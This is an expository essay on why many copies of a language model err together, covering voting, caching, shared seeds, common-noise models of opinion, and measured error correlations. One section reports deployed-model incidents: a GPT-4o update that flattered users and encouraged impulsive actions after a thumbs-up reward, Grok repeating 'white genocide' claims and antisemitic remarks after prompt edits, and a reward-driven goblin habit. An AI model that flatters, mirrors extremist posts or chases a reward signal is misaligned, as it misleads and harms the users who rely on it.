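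Neither ρ nor the effective number includes the overall bias μ, because a constant has no variance. The bias adds μ² to the mean squared error for any number of copies. With μ = 2 metres, the typical error of the million copies' mean is 3.7 metres instead of 3.2. Using a median or trimmed mean instead doesn't remove the shared part of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that if every answer moves up by the same amount, so does any mean, median or trimmed mean of them.

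### The same accuracy, very different crowds

When there are only two possible answers, a crowd usually decides by majority vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) contrasts two cases in which each copy is right 80% of the time. In the first, each copy is right with probability 0.8 on every question, independently of the others. In the second, all copies are right on the same 80% of questions and wrong on the rest.

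When 1,001 copies vote independently, as in the first world, about 801 of them are right on each question, with a standard deviation of about 13. A wrong majority would require a deviation of more than 20 standard deviations. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on the probability of such a failure. If K voters choose independently between two answers, and the likelier answer leads by γ in probability, it fails to win with probability at most exp(−Kγ²/2). Here γ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bound is below 10⁻⁷⁸. In the second world, all 1,001 copies always give the same answer, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy.

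Testing one copy per question can't distinguish these worlds, however many questions we ask. Two copies per question can. In the first world they disagree on 32% of questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and in the second they never disagree. If r(q) is the probability that a copy is right on question q, the correlation between two copies' correctness is

ρ = Var(r(q))/(0.8 × 0.2)

This is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

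Real models lie somewhere in between. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, interpolate with a simple device: with probability ρ all copies cast one shared vote, and otherwise they vote independently. For ρ = 0.5 and 80% accuracy, the majority of 1,001 copies is right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90% of cases. But accuracy and ρ together still don't settle how well the crowd does, as the last row of this table shows:

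| Probability that a copy is right | ρ | Two copies disagree | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 0 | 32% | practically 100% |
| 1 on 80% of questions, 0 on 20% | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 on 40%, 0.8 on 50%, 0 on 10% | 0.5 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 on two thirds, 0.4 on one third | 0.5 | 16% | 67% |

In the last row, voting lowers accuracy because on a third of the questions a single copy is right only 40% of the time, and among 1,001 copies the wrong answer almost always wins. Liu proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions with r(q) above one half, plus half the share with r(q) exactly one half. Liu also derives the range of this limit for a given accuracy and ρ. With 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the limit can be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Even at ρ = 0.1, it may be as low as 85%.

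In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large enough majority is practically infallible if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters notoriously violate the independence premise. Under premises they consider more defensible, they prove that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The last row of the table shows that even this weaker conclusion needs some limit on the number of questions that most voters get wrong.

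When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer can win with far less than half of the votes. In the records of 500 mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick studied, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer across 256 attempts was right on 45% of the problems. On many of these, most attempts were wrong, but the errors were spread over different answers, so the correct one still came first. At least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting only finds the answer the model gives most often, and adding votes beyond about 64 barely changed the result.

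### When the random draws are not separate

All of this assumes that the copies share only the weights, the prompt and the question, and that each copy adds its own randomness. Four common arrangements violate this assumption.

If the temperature is zero and every copy gets the same prompt, all the copies return the same answer. These answers are constants, so they are still formally independent. Once we know what the model will answer, we learn nothing new about one copy's answer by seeing another's. But the residual u has disappeared, ρ is 1, and a million copies give no more information than one. A low temperature has nearly the same effect. Liu put 8,192 yes-or-no questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.2, and two answers to the same question differed in correctness on only 51 of them. Varying the prompts restores some differences at any temperature, because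 the choice of prompt then acts as the random draw.

Reusing answers also undermines independence, but less visibly. To save money and time, many programs store the model's answers and return a stored one when the same prompt comes up again. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, found in the LangChain framework, which keeps one answer per prompt. Suppose five million people send the same prompt to a service of this design, and a fresh copy would answer yes with probability 0.7. Everyone gets the same answer, which is yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3, whereas fresh copies would divide about 70 to 30. The limit is now random even though the weights, the prompt and the question are fixed. If the service stores 20 separate answers and hands them out evenly, the variance of the residual part falls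 only to B/20, however many people ask.

Reusing answers can also distort measurements of ρ. To test this, Liu deliberately repeated each fresh answer three times on 128 problems. The first two answers to a problem then always agreed, as if the model had no randomness left to average out. The forecast accuracy of larger votes narrowed to a single number, which differed from the observed accuracy by up to 0.78 percentage points. Dai and colleagues address this problem with a store that keeps a sequence of separate answers for each prompt and lets the programmer specify where answers must repeat and where they must be independent.

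A shared random seed can act as common noise, correlating the answers of copies that never communicate. The seed is the starting value from which a computer generates "random" numbers, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Copies with the same seed and prompt, running on the same software, normally give the same answer at any temperature. If their prompts differ, a shared seed can still make them agree more often. Suppose one copy has a 0.7 probability of answering yes and another has a 0.6 probability, and each answers yes when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability. They disagree 46% of the time if each draws its own number, but only 10% of the time if they share one, because they then disagree only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7.

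De Finetti's theorem helps diagnose such cases. If the copies are exchangeable and their number has no limit, some shared factor makes their answers independent once we know it. If the answers remain correlated when the weights, prompt and question are fixed, our list of shared factors is incomplete. In the caching example, the missing factor is the stored answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a missing factor in their own data, which came from teams of copies estimating quantities that nobody can look up. For one model, the residuals of two teammates had a correlation of 0.65 before they had communicated, because different runs had used different versions of the prompt and teammates always came from the same run. When they measured each answer against the average for its run as well as its question, the correlations for all the models fell to between −0.010 and 0.032.

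The remaining way for copies to lose independence is to read a common transcript. If they all read the same discussion before they answer, any accident in it reaches all of them. Suppose the first copy to speak is right with probability 0.8, and 1,000 others read its answer and each separately sides with it nine times in ten. About 90% of them then agree with the first copy, whether or not it is right. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as the first copy, and adding a million more readers would not improve it. Like the celebrity's influence in the linear model, the first copy's influence doesn't shrink as the population grows.

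## Changes that reach every copy at once

In every example so far, the weights and the prompt stayed fixed while the copies were running. In a real service, an operator can edit the system prompt or install new weights while millions of conversations are under way, and every copy then works from the new version. In a model of the population, such a change is a random event that affects all agents at once, which mathematicians call common noise. The shocks Bᵢ in the linear model are own noise, because they affect each agent separately.

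### A shock that does not average out

One additional term brings common noise into the linear model:

dXᵢ = −κ(Xᵢ − X̄) dt + σ dBᵢ + ν dW

W is another Brownian motion, independent of all the Bᵢ. It carries no index i because every agent receives the same W, and ν sets the size of the common shocks. If all agents start at m, averaging the N equations gives

Var(X̄) = σ²t/N + ν²t

The first term is the one that the model had without common noise. The second has no N in it. With σ = 0.1, ν = 0.01 and t = 100, the two sources contribute these standard deviations to the population average:

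| Agents | From own noise | From common noise | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

At any time, the contributions are equal when N = σ²/ν², which is 100 here. Although the common shocks are only a tenth as strong as each agent's own, they affect the average more than the agents' own shocks do in any population of more than 100.

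A survey on a single day can't detect shocks that reach every copy. Subtracting the equation for the average opinion from the equation for agent i removes the common noise W, so opinions are scattered around their average exactly as they would be without it. With κ = 0.5, they form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting that the whole curve has moved requires repeated surveys or a comparison with a second population that the shocks didn't reach.

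The coupling proof needs just one change. Each imaginary twin must receive the common noise too, and drift towards m + νW(t), which is the expected opinion of an agent for someone who knows the history of W:

dYᵢ = −κ(Yᵢ − m − νW) dt + σ dBᵢ + ν dW

The common noise W then cancels from the gap between agent and twin, and the mean square of that gap is still at most (V₀ + σ²t)/N. But because W enters all the twins, they are now independent only once W is known. Given W, the agents become independent as the population grows, but the limit stays random. This is called conditional propagation of chaos. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, warn that common randomness can keep a population correlated even when it is infinitely large. In the example, two agents in a very large population have a correlation of 0.5 at t = 100. With only their own noise, two agents took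 until t = 10,000 to become that correlated, and only because the population had no more than 10,000 members.

Anchors help less against common noise than against own noise. An anchor of weight β = 0.05 limits the standard deviation of the average to ν/√(2β), or about 0.03, which stops the average from drifting without limit. But adding agents doesn't reduce this further, and the standard deviation stays at about 0.03 whether there are five thousand agents or five million.

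### An opinion density that stays random

The linear model has no camps, since everyone drifts towards the same average. Chen and colleagues put both kinds of noise into a continuous-time version of bounded confidence:

dXᵢ = −(1/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) dt + σ(t, Xᵢ) dBᵢ + ν dW

The function k(x) equals x if |x| ≤ R and 0 otherwise, so R is the confidence bound. Each agent's own noise may be stronger at some opinions or times than at others. The common noise term, called environmental noise, represents outside events and moves every agent equally.

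As N grows, the sum over agents turns into an average over a density of opinions p:

dY = −(k∗p)(Y) dt + σ(t, Y) dB + ν dW

Here (k∗p)(y) = ∫ k(y − z) p(z) dz is the average pull on an agent at opinion y. The equation looks like an ordinary mean-field equation, except for what p means. It is the density of the typical agent's opinion given the history of W so far. A different history of common shocks produces a different p, and the density obeys an equation with a random term of its own:

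dp = ∂²/∂x² [½(σ² + ν²) p] dt + ∂/∂x [(k∗p) p] dt − ν (∂p/∂x) dW

The middle term on the right-hand side gathers opinions into clusters. The last term shifts the whole density left or right with each common shock. Each copy's own noise appears only through σ², which spreads the density smoothly, because the noise's random effects on individuals average out.

If σ is a constant, we can solve for the effect of W exactly. Let q be the density that would result without common noise from the same starting opinions. Then

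p(t, x) = q(t, x − νW(t))

so common noise shifts the entire pattern of opinion and leaves its shape alone. The reason is that bounded confidence depends only on differences between opinions, and a shock that moves everyone equally leaves every difference as it was. Two camps at 0.2 and 0.85 might end up at 0.3 and 0.95 on one occasion and at 0.1 and 0.75 on another, but they are 0.65 apart each time. The number of camps is predictable and their location isn't. When σ varies with opinion, the shift carries agents into regions with more or less own noise, and the shape becomes random as well.

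The result also depends on the shock reaching every agent equally. Suppose R = 0.25 and two agents' opinions are 0.2 apart. If a shock raises only the higher opinion by 0.1, the gap becomes 0.3, which is more than R, and the agents stop influencing each other. A change to a chatbot reaches only the people who use it, so it could in principle split a community that would have moved together if the change had reached everyone.

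Under common noise, the distribution of opinions across the population at a given moment differs from the probability distribution of a single agent's opinion before the shocks are known. The two coincide in the classical theory. In the linear example at t = 100, the population's standard deviation is 0.1 whatever the common shocks are, while a single agent's opinion has a standard deviation of 0.14. Simulating one agent many times, with fresh common shocks each time, would therefore overestimate how much the population disagrees.

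Chen and colleagues prove convergence only for a smoothed version of the interaction in their equations, in which influence fades out quickly near the distance R instead of stopping abruptly. The standard bounds grow exponentially with the steepness of the cutoff, and a sharp threshold is infinitely steep. Their theorem therefore ties the amount of smoothing to log N, so the interaction approaches the sharp threshold very slowly as the population grows. They also show that the density equation has a solution for all time if own noise is strong enough or the starting opinions are not too concentrated. Otherwise, their proof guarantees a solution only for a limited period.

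Nikolaev (2024) removes the smoothing in *Quantitative Relative Entropy Estimates for Interacting Particle Systems with Common Noise*. The interaction only has to be bounded and square-integrable, and the sharp threshold satisfies both conditions. Nikolaev compares the joint density of any r of the N agents, given the common noise, with that of r independent agents. The expected squared distance between the two densities is at most of order r/N over any fixed period. The method requires each agent to have its own noise that never dies out. Nikolaev also proves a conditional counterpart of Sznitman's equivalence: if pairs of agents become independent given the common noise, the empirical distribution converges to the random density.

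### Common noise that nobody put in

In these models W is there from the start. Bally and Löcherbach (2026), in *Emergence of Common Noise*, show that it can also arise in a population whose members have only separate sources of randomness. Their motivating example is a network of neurons, each of which receives a great many small random signals from the others. During a short interval of length dt, agent j sends out a random input vⱼ, and every agent receives the same total:

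S = (v₁ + v₂ + ⋯ + v_N)/√N

The inputs must be independent and have mean zero. The variance of vⱼ is f(xⱼ) dt, which may depend on the sender's current state xⱼ. Each term in the sum becomes negligible as N grows, but the variance of the total doesn't shrink, because it equals the average of f over the population, times dt. By the central limit theorem the total is approximately normal, and over many intervals the totals accumulate into a Brownian motion that the whole population shares. Bally and Löcherbach prove that over any fixed period the population differs from a limit with common noise by at most a constant divided by √N. Earlier work on the neuron model had proved a rate of only N^(−1/10), using a different measure of distance.

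Emergent common noise depends on dividing the sum of the agents' inputs by √N. With 10,000 agents whose inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, this makes each input worth about 0.001 to a receiver, and together they move the receiver by about 0.1. Dividing by N, as in an ordinary average, reduces the combined effect to about 0.001, and it vanishes as the population grows. Each input must therefore be tiny, but much stronger than it would be in an ordinary average.

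Copies that all read one feed meet some of these conditions. If the feed isn't personalised, they are equally exposed to it. Whether the scaling holds depends on what they respond to in the feed. A copy that responds to the average of all posts gives each post a weight of 1/N, so the noise disappears as N grows. The square-root scaling appears if copies respond to an imbalance relative to its usual size, for example because the platform labels a view as trending when posts in favour exceed the normal number by two or three standard deviations. A chance imbalance of that relative size is about as likely among a million posts as among a thousand, and every reader sees the label.

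The mean-zero condition is harder to satisfy when copies also write the posts. For a given question, the copies draw their posts separately, but the posts share the model's leaning. A leaning of 0.01 per post, summed over N = 10,000 posts and divided by √N, comes to 1, which is ten times the random part, and this total grows with the population. The theorem therefore applies only to the posts with the shared leaning subtracted, and the leaning has to enter the equation separately, as part of the drift.

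Copies that share a feed probably get common noise more often from simple sampling error, which needs no special scaling. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the feed can show it only a sample of posts. Suppose every copy sees the same 20 posts, picked at random from a population whose opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of those posts will typically differ from the population average by 0.2/√20, or 0.045, and the error will be the same for every copy. If each copy read a separate random sample of 20 posts, the errors would cancel out across the population.

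In *Conditional propagation of chaos for systems of particles with polynomial interactions* (2026), Bally and Löcherbach extend their result to inputs that groups of agents produce together. For groups of two, each pair contributes the product of its members' random signals, multiplied by a weight. The weights can differ between pairs, so the agents no longer have to be exchangeable. Common noise still emerges if no agent appears in too large a part of the total and the weights are sufficiently spread out. In their example, a pair's weight falls with the distance between its members, much as people in a long discussion reply mostly to the posts just above their own. Equal weights for all pairs would not work, because the total would then be essentially the square of a single sum, which doesn't follow a bell curve. The proven rate is slow, since halving the bound on the squared error requires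 a population at least 64 times as large.

### Documented changes to deployed models

Companies have described several changes that reached all copies of a model within hours or days. One began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished the next day, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

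OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

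The term ν dW describes this episode badly because a copy that agrees with everybody pushes different users in different directions, even though all copies changed in the same way. Suppose the update moves every user's opinion 10 percent further from the midpoint of the scale. In a population that is symmetric about the midpoint, the average stays the same and the standard deviation rises by 10 percent. Nikolaev allows for this by letting the strength of the common noise, ν(t, x), depend on the agent's opinion x, so that a common shock can widen or narrow the distribution instead of shifting it.

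Three weeks later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone modified the prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used to answer users' posts on the social network X. xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so even when users asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned, or what had happened in a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC got similar replies when it questioned Grok itself, as one would expect if the cause was a shared prompt and not the users' conversations.

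A few lines of text had redirected every copy of the bot, with no change to the weights. xAI reversed the edit and admitted that whoever made it had "circumvented" the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

That promise didn't make all common changes visible. On 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot introduced old instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the bot mirrored posts on X even when they were extremist, and that xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. In posts covered by the television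 station KEYT, xAI said the change was active for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the company's published prompts for another of the instructions xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and could not find it. An outsider who relied on those prompts to date the common shocks would have missed this one.

The clearest case from 2026 is a verbal habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several generations of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, a reward meant to encourage its playful style had scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than answers that didn't in 76.2 percent of the datasets that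 OpenAI checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", which is nearly 80 times as many per response as in other answers.

During training, goblins also became more frequent in answers given without the Nerdy personality's prompt, by nearly the same proportion, because both kinds of answer came from the same weights. Two products with different system prompts can thus receive the same shock even if the company meant to change only one of them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. That model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its programming tool Codex.

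### From a changed model to a changed opinion

All of these changes arrived suddenly, so a common jump describes them better than a Brownian motion. In the linear model, we replace ν dW with dJ, where J(t) is the sum of the jumps Z₁, Z₂, … that have occurred by time t. The conditional argument still works with J in place of νW, so the agents are nearly independent once we know the jumps. If the jumps are independent, have mean zero and variance s², and arrive at random at an average rate λ, they add λs²t to the variance of the population average. Over long periods, they act like common noise with ν² = λs².

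OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. Suppose, for illustration, that each shifted the average opinion on some issue by about 0.02 in a random direction. The total shift over the year would then have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √5, or about 0.045, however many people use the service. But the goblin example gives some reason to doubt that the directions are random. Each new model reuses data and training methods from earlier ones, so a tendency can grow from one version to the next. Five shifts of 0.02 in the same direction would add up to 0.1.

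A rollback is a second jump that cancels the first. When the copies themselves are the population, it works almost completely: a fresh copy of the restored version has the same probability of each answer as before the update, and only conversations that started in between still carry traces. People don't revert in this way. Taylor's model of a population with an outside source gives an idea of what remains. Assume that people influence each other symmetrically, so that their mutual influence cancels out of the average x̄, and that the assistant pulls everyone with the same strength b:

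dx̄/dt = b(c(t) − x̄)

Suppose the average starts at the assistant's usual position, and a faulty update moves c by an amount h for D days before the company reverses it. By then, the average has moved by h(1 − e^(−bD)). If b is 1 percent a day, which is again an assumption, a fault moves the average by 0.7 percent of h if it lasts 16 hours, 5 percent if it lasts five days, and 97 percent if it lasts a year. Most known incidents are ones that users noticed and companies soon reversed. In this model, a small shift in c that nobody notices for a year moves the average about as far as a shift twenty times as large that is reversed after five days.

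None of the companies' accounts includes a measurement of b or h, or of users' opinions before and after a change. We know roughly when the changes took place, how long they lasted and how they affected the answers. For the May incident, even the sign of the effect is uncertain, since people who ask about baseball and get a reply about South Africa may trust the bot less. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. This suggests that people can care a great deal about a shared change, but it doesn't show whether their views on anything else moved.

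The companies are in the best position to measure the effect of an update. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users while everyone else keeps the old one, and comparing the two groups removes common noise. For GPT-4o, it used this test to record ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Researchers outside the company had no comparison group because the whole service changed over within two days. They could have surveyed users before and after that weekend. A larger sample would have given a more precise figure for each date, but it would not have separated the effect of the update from that of everything else that happened in between.

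## How strongly the errors of copies are correlated

The error correlation ρ limits how many independent answers a crowd of copies can be equivalent to. No theorem gives the value of ρ, so researchers have to measure it by asking many copies of the same model many questions with known answers.

### Thirty copies on questions that nobody can look up

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to Fermi questions, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 529 questions in teams of 2 to 30 copies. In the first round, the copies in a team received the same prompt and did not see each other's answers.

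The true values run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, so the errors are measured in orders of magnitude. An answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. The team's answer is the geometric mean of its members' answers, so its error is the arithmetic mean of theirs.

A single copy came within a factor of about three of the truth on 12 to 34 percent of the questions, depending on the model, and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 percent. Averaging the copies' answers removes little of this error because the copies share nearly all of it. The error shared on a question made up a median of 0.906 of the variance, and ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across models. At the median, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers.

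Teams of thirty copies therefore reduced the error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7 percent, and by at most 5.4 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the team was no better than one copy. To find out how much averaging could have helped, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of every recorded error but gave it a random sign, so that errors on each question were equally likely to fall above or below the truth. Averaging thirty such answers would have cut the error by 74 to 79 percent.

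The copies had not influenced one another, so influence cannot explain the small gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked this by assembling artificial teams at random from a model's approximately 350 answers to each question. The median difference in error between the real and artificial teams was 0.005 orders of magnitude. For a given question, the copies' answers were as independent as separate random draws should be.

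All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. This tendency explains a median of 17 percent of the shared error variance. The rest varies from question to question, so it is much harder to correct.

### How a new prompt became a second shared factor

The correlation of 0.65 between teammates' residuals, which different versions of the prompt had caused, came from Qwen3-8B, one of the 15 models. In July 2026, partway through the experiment, a new prompt replaced the original, with instructions to break the quantity into factors and carefully track powers of ten. The run records didn't include the prompt version, so Fortuna and Bertalanič had to infer it from the length of the prompts.

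For Qwen3-8B, the question accounts for 91.6 percent of the error variance, the run for 5.5 percent, and the individual draw for 2.9 percent. Measuring each answer against the average for its question removes only the question's share, leaving 8.4 percent. Teammates share the run's 5.5 percent, so they have about 0.65 of the remaining variance in common, even though the run contributes little to the total.

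The change of prompt is also a measured example of a shock that reaches every copy. In the six models run with both prompts, the new one lowered the average size of the error by 0.20 orders of magnitude. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the average signed error fell from 1.28 to 0.69, so the edit lowered the copies' estimates by a factor of nearly four on average. The finding about shared errors does not depend on the mixture of prompts, since a second set of answers to the same questions, all with the new prompt, gave a median ρ of 0.915.

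### Temperature, debate and recalibration

A higher temperature makes copies disagree more, but it does not necessarily make a team of them more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread within teams more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1 percent at most. For Qwen3-14B, the variance of the residuals rose from 0.43 to 0.70, while the shared variance fell only from 6.74 to 6.45. ρ therefore fell from 0.94 to 0.90, mainly because the individual copies had become noisier.

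A crowd can get much worse while ρ falls almost to zero. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, adding strong random noise to the model's internal calculations, different for each copy, lowered ρ by 0.97 but raised the team's error by 1.2 orders of magnitude. A low ρ is a good sign only if the shared error itself is small. Skipping one of the model's 28 layers was the only change in that test that clearly improved the teams, cutting their error by about 11 percent. Every copy skipped the same layer, so the gain did not come from making copies differ. The test covered only one model and 150 questions.

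Debate reduced disagreement among copies but not their shared error. In teams of five, copies twice read their teammates' answers and revised their own. The typical spread within a team fell by 93 percent, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended on the same number for at least half of the questions. The shared error stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 400. Averaging and debate together cut the error by 2.1 percent and took fifteen times the computation of a single answer. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

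Recalibration uses information from outside the crowd. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line relating a model's average estimates to the true values on nine tenths of the questions, and used it to correct the estimates on the remaining tenth. With this correction, teams of thirty had an error 4.3 percent below that of a single uncorrected copy, compared with 1.5 percent without it. The correction removed the overall bias μ but changed the shared variance by a median of only 0.5 percent. Two questions with the same estimate receive the same correction, even if one estimate is too high and the other too low.

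Averaging works better when the copies' answers scatter widely around the truth. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. The median of many answers from one model was consistently more accurate than its answer at temperature zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 15 of these container questions and found a lower median ρ, 0.76. Using thirty copies cut the error by 21.7 percent for gpt-oss-20b, whose ρ was 0.19, but by only 2.1 percent for the typical model.

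### Ten verdicts on the same text

Companies often use a language model to classify texts, and ask it about each text several times to be safe. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the repetition adds. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights judged whether proposed solutions to reasoning problems were correct. Each model gave ten verdicts on each of 250 solutions from the public benchmark VerifyBench, under three prompts. Human annotators had already labelled the solutions as right or wrong.

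The calculation treats right and wrong solutions separately. Otherwise, even a perfect judge would appear to have highly correlated verdicts, because it would accept every right solution ten times and reject every wrong one ten times. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model under the standard prompt, ten more verdicts would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

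Anyone who overlooks the correlation will overrate the AI model. If ten verdicts agree and we assume they are independent, we will infer that mistakes are rare. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that assumes independence and estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels. It underestimated the errors in all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and difficulty level. The median underestimate was 0.31 for the sum of two rates, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and the share of right ones that it rejects.

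The value of ρ depends on the task as well as the model. Two different models had a correlation of 0.59 on the Fermi questions. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports an average of 0.285 among seven different models on questions with four options.

### Recent models in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from the others. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, gave each player one of two secret conventions for reading hints. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play this card" and a hint about rank means "keep it". Convention B reverses these meanings. Five commercial models read the record of the first two rounds of each of 250 games and named every player's convention, four times per game.

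Each player has three teammates, so a team is safe as long as one of the three reads that player correctly. The table shows how often a copy of each model misread a player who had received at least one hint, and how often three copies all did:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% |
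| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

From the first row to the last, the error of a single copy falls by almost two thirds, but joint failure falls by less than half. Most of the mistakes that disappeared in the better models were ones that only some copies made. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three copies made the same mistake 41 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Opus 5.5. Beaumaster and Schrater also calculate that three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all fail as rarely as 1.64 independent readers of the same accuracy would, and three copies of Opus 5.5 as rarely as 1.11.

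Shared errors harm some teams and help others. Suppose two copies are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with identical ones. If one mistake is enough to make the task fail, it fails 36 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with identical ones. A crowd that relies on averaging or voting needs some members to be right when others are wrong, so shared errors hurt it.

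### Hard questions make any crowd err together

All of these figures may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the similarity of the copies. An ambiguous hint in Hanabi would mislead almost any reader, so three unrelated readers would also fail together more often than if their errors were independent. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with a statistical model in which errors are linked only by how hard each player is to read and how accurate each language model is. They applied it to all players, including those who had received no hint.

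Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong about 16.2 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen 0.9 percent of the time, and accounting for shared difficulty raises the prediction to about 9.8 percent. The remaining 6.4 points are mistakes particular to Opus 5.5. For GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, difficulty explained all the failures shared by all copies, so only the more accurate models had shared failures beyond what difficulty predicts.

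The three copies also share the transcript they read. To separate its effect from that of shared weights, Beaumaster and Schrater formed teams of different Claude models that read the same transcript. These teams jointly misread 7.5 percent of the players who had received a hint, compared with about 10.3 percent (a geometric mean) for teams made of copies of one of the same four models. Roughly three quarters of the joint failure remained when the teammates had different weights. We cannot add this share to the share due to difficulty, because players are difficult to read when their transcripts are ambiguous. The four models also come from one company and may share weaknesses.

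People's errors are also correlated. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed existing records of people who labelled images, judged the emotions of actors in short clips, or forecast political events. For the images, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was 2.7 for both the clips and the forecasts. So finding that the members of a crowd fail together far more often than independence predicts is not enough to show that they are copies.

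Difficulty explains less of the correlation between errors when answers are numbers. On a hard Fermi question, people might guess far too high or far too low, and their errors would then cancel. The test with random signs kept every question as hard as before and removed only the common direction of the errors, yet the gain from averaging rose from 1.7 percent to at least 74 percent. Averaging the copies' answers therefore helps little because the copies err on the same side. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so difficulty and direction cannot be separated in this way.

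An operator also can't easily identify the difficult questions in advance. In one prompt, Zhang and Martinez had the models rate the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5. The ratings explained between 0 and 35 percent of the excess variance that the correlation produces. One model rated all 250 items either 1 or 2.

Adding more copies doesn't remove the errors they share, whatever the source of those errors, but the best remedy depends on the source. A clearer transcript would help any set of readers. Using a different model helps only with mistakes specific to the first one.

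### Mistaken answer keys and small models

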